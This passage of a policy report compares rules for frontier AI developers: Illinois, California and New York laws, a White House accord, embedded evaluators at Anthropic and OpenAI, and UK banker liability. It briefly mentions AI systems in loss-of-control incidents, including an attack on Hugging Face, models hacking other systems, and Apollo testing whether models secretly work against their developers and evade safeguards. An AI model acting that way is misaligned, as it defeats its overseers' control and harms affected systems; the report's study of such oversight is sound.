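Illinois has gone furthest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess the internal controls that support it. This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets requirements for the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and for publishing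 their reports. It also notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, developers in Illinois must also file a statement with the state from 2027 naming contact people, who need not be the people responsible for safety.

The audit could still make the roles inside a company matter more in practice, because the auditor can check that the reviews promised in the company's framework took place before the CEO decided. However, the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as a check of compliance with the law's framework requirements, and each developer writes its own framework, so a company that promises less gives its auditor less to check. The first audits are more than a year away, and the largest developers will have released dozens of models by then.

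Two more California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern AI certifiers and auditors. The first version of SB 813, in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The 2025 drafts of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, as drafted then, would have created a post inside a developer. But if a certificate protects a company in court, the manager who obtains it becomes much more important and has a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

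State attorneys general enforce the three frontier laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits, and that California allows them only for employees who suffer retaliation. The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

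A lawsuit by the state could cost much more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A court can make a company pay for its culture, but it's hard to identify which executive is responsible for that culture.

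### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence" with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended but didn't sign. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Microsoft later signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for responsible development that British hosts negotiated that autumn.

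The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. It will "empower an internal team" to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the faults. It will have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls. An independent board committee will receive reports from all these people and make sure the company deals with the problems they find.

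This is close to the three lines model, but the same internal team has to check the controls and make sure the company fixes them, so it is not fully independent of the work it checks. The accord also does not assign decision rights. A company could comply with it and have a good internal team, auditor and committee, yet still let the CEO release a model that all three thought unsafe.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it creates no legal duty, penalty, supervising agency or certification, and names no auditors. According to the accord's text, it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law.

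The government may still have some power over the signatories. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might punish a developer that breaks a public promise. This would work best for promises that anyone can check, such as hiring an auditor, whereas a company could defend almost any set of controls as "robust". Cato also welcomes letting each company choose its auditor without government licensing. This avoids a slow and possibly clumsy licensing office, but it also lets companies pass over auditors known for reporting bad news.

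On 3 December, US officials met the signatories and the White House announced the deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January, four months after the signing. Directors may therefore start their oversight after managers have chosen the team, the auditor and the standards.

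On 18 September, before the accord, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm would test its models from inside the company, and that each of them expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers get company computers, office space and the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use, but they can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic builds its models.

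METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission, which it could not do when it reviewed the August risk report. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment showed that even narrow categories can cover a lot of information.

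Infobae reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic could end its agreement with METR, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Accenture's independence is more doubtful than METR's. Anthropic's own conditions for an evaluator include financial independence, but Accenture earns money by helping other businesses use AI, so it has a reason to want its partner's models to look safe. Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for paying independent evaluators.

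OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and says their work supports its commitments under the accord. ITPro describes what each will do. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a specialist consultant than an auditor. None of the four will examine how executives make decisions.

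### Compulsory chief AI officers in government

No law described here makes a company appoint a chief AI officer. Japan requires its national government bodies to have one. The United States has required one in federal agencies since March 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget gave them 60 days to name someone. Agencies could give the role to an official who already had another job, and many chose their chief information officer or chief data officer. The officers could waive safety rules for a particular use of AI, but had to record and report the waiver. This resembles, on a small scale, requiring anyone who overrules a company's safety executive to do so in writing, which would strengthen that executive.

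In April 2025 the Trump administration kept the post but described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Rules on high-impact AI remained, but the emphasis shifted to faster adoption. If a law creates an office without fixing its powers, the next government or CEO can change what the office does.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2024 that the government had met all 13 of the AI management and staffing requirements it examined. That shows that an order can get posts filled and councils set up within months, but not that any agency used AI more safely. In 2023, before the requirement, the same office found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of 20 agencies' lists of their AI uses. A better test would be to repeat that check and see whether the lists improved most at agencies where the officer had no other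 job.

### Whether the law should name a person

The table compares the rules for AI companies with Britain's rules for senior bankers, which do name a person.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires inside the company | When it applies | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable models, if they sign | Four functions, one of them for an executive who doesn't run research or products | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Company fines under the Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
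| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployers | Competent people to oversee each system | Not yet | Company fines |
| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | A description of internal governance | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the same size | Much the same as California | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
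| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the same size | A yearly outside audit, and contact people | Contacts from 2027, audits from 2028 | Attorney general enforces; no private lawsuits |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | No legal penalty |
| UK senior managers regime | Banks and other financial firms | A named individual for each area of the business | Since 2016 for banks | Fines and bans for the individual, as well as for the firm |

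Britain adopted its Senior Managers Regime for banks after a parliamentary commission found in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. At HBOS, for example, the regulator fined only one executive, the head of corporate lending. Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who covers what. Regulators approve the most senior appointments in advance. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area, but only if they prove the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

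The map would be useful at an AI developer even if no regulator fined anyone. Before OpenAI's test in July, for example, it would have recorded who was responsible for isolating the agents.

Historical evidence suggests that bankers take more care when their own money is at stake. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws shielded some of the household wealth of bankers who married after the laws passed. The banks they managed borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Because the bankers did not choose when their states changed the law, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of cautious and reckless banks. The evidence on the British regime is weaker. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95%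 of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but few firms would criticise the rules to their own regulator.

Holding individuals responsible risks making scapegoats of them. When TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, the system failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier running the system was ready. He was the only executive they fined, although the decision to go ahead had reached the board. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and only one of its executives, head of information security Timothy Brown, in 2023 over what they had told investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of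 the case the next year, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years.

Both men held technical posts below the CEO, as a safety executive would. If the law punished the safety executive whenever a model did harm, a CEO could override her and let her take the blame. The law can prevent this by holding liable whoever has the authority to decide. At OpenAI that would be the CEO or the delegate who approves a release, and at Anthropic the CEO and the responsible scaling officer. A safety executive who only advises would be liable if her advice was dishonest. If the CEO overruled her, a written record of it would protect her.

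Personal liability can also put off good candidates. In *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021) found that people in India became less willing to serve after the country increased directors' personal liability, especially at companies with a high risk of lawsuits or regulatory trouble. AI developers face these risks, and few people are qualified to oversee one. British banks have complained more about slow approvals, and in July 2025 the government and regulators consulted on making the regime lighter. If an AI developer had to wait three months for approval of a new safety chief, it would have an acting one through several releases.

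Liability would deter part-time directors more than executives at the largest developers, who earn enough to accept some personal risk. A law could therefore impose liability on executives first and leave directors with the oversight duties they already have.

Defining "reasonable steps" is harder. Bank regulators know roughly what a careful manager does before moving five million accounts to a new system, but there is no agreed list of precautions for a developer about to run a thousand agents in a test environment, and a court judging after a disaster will find nearly any precaution inadequate. Until such a list exists, the fairest law would punish executives for clear failures, such as skipping a test the company had promised or hiding a bad result, but not for honest misjudgements about new dangers. The Illinois audits could help build this list from 2028, because their published reports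 should show which precautions developers take.
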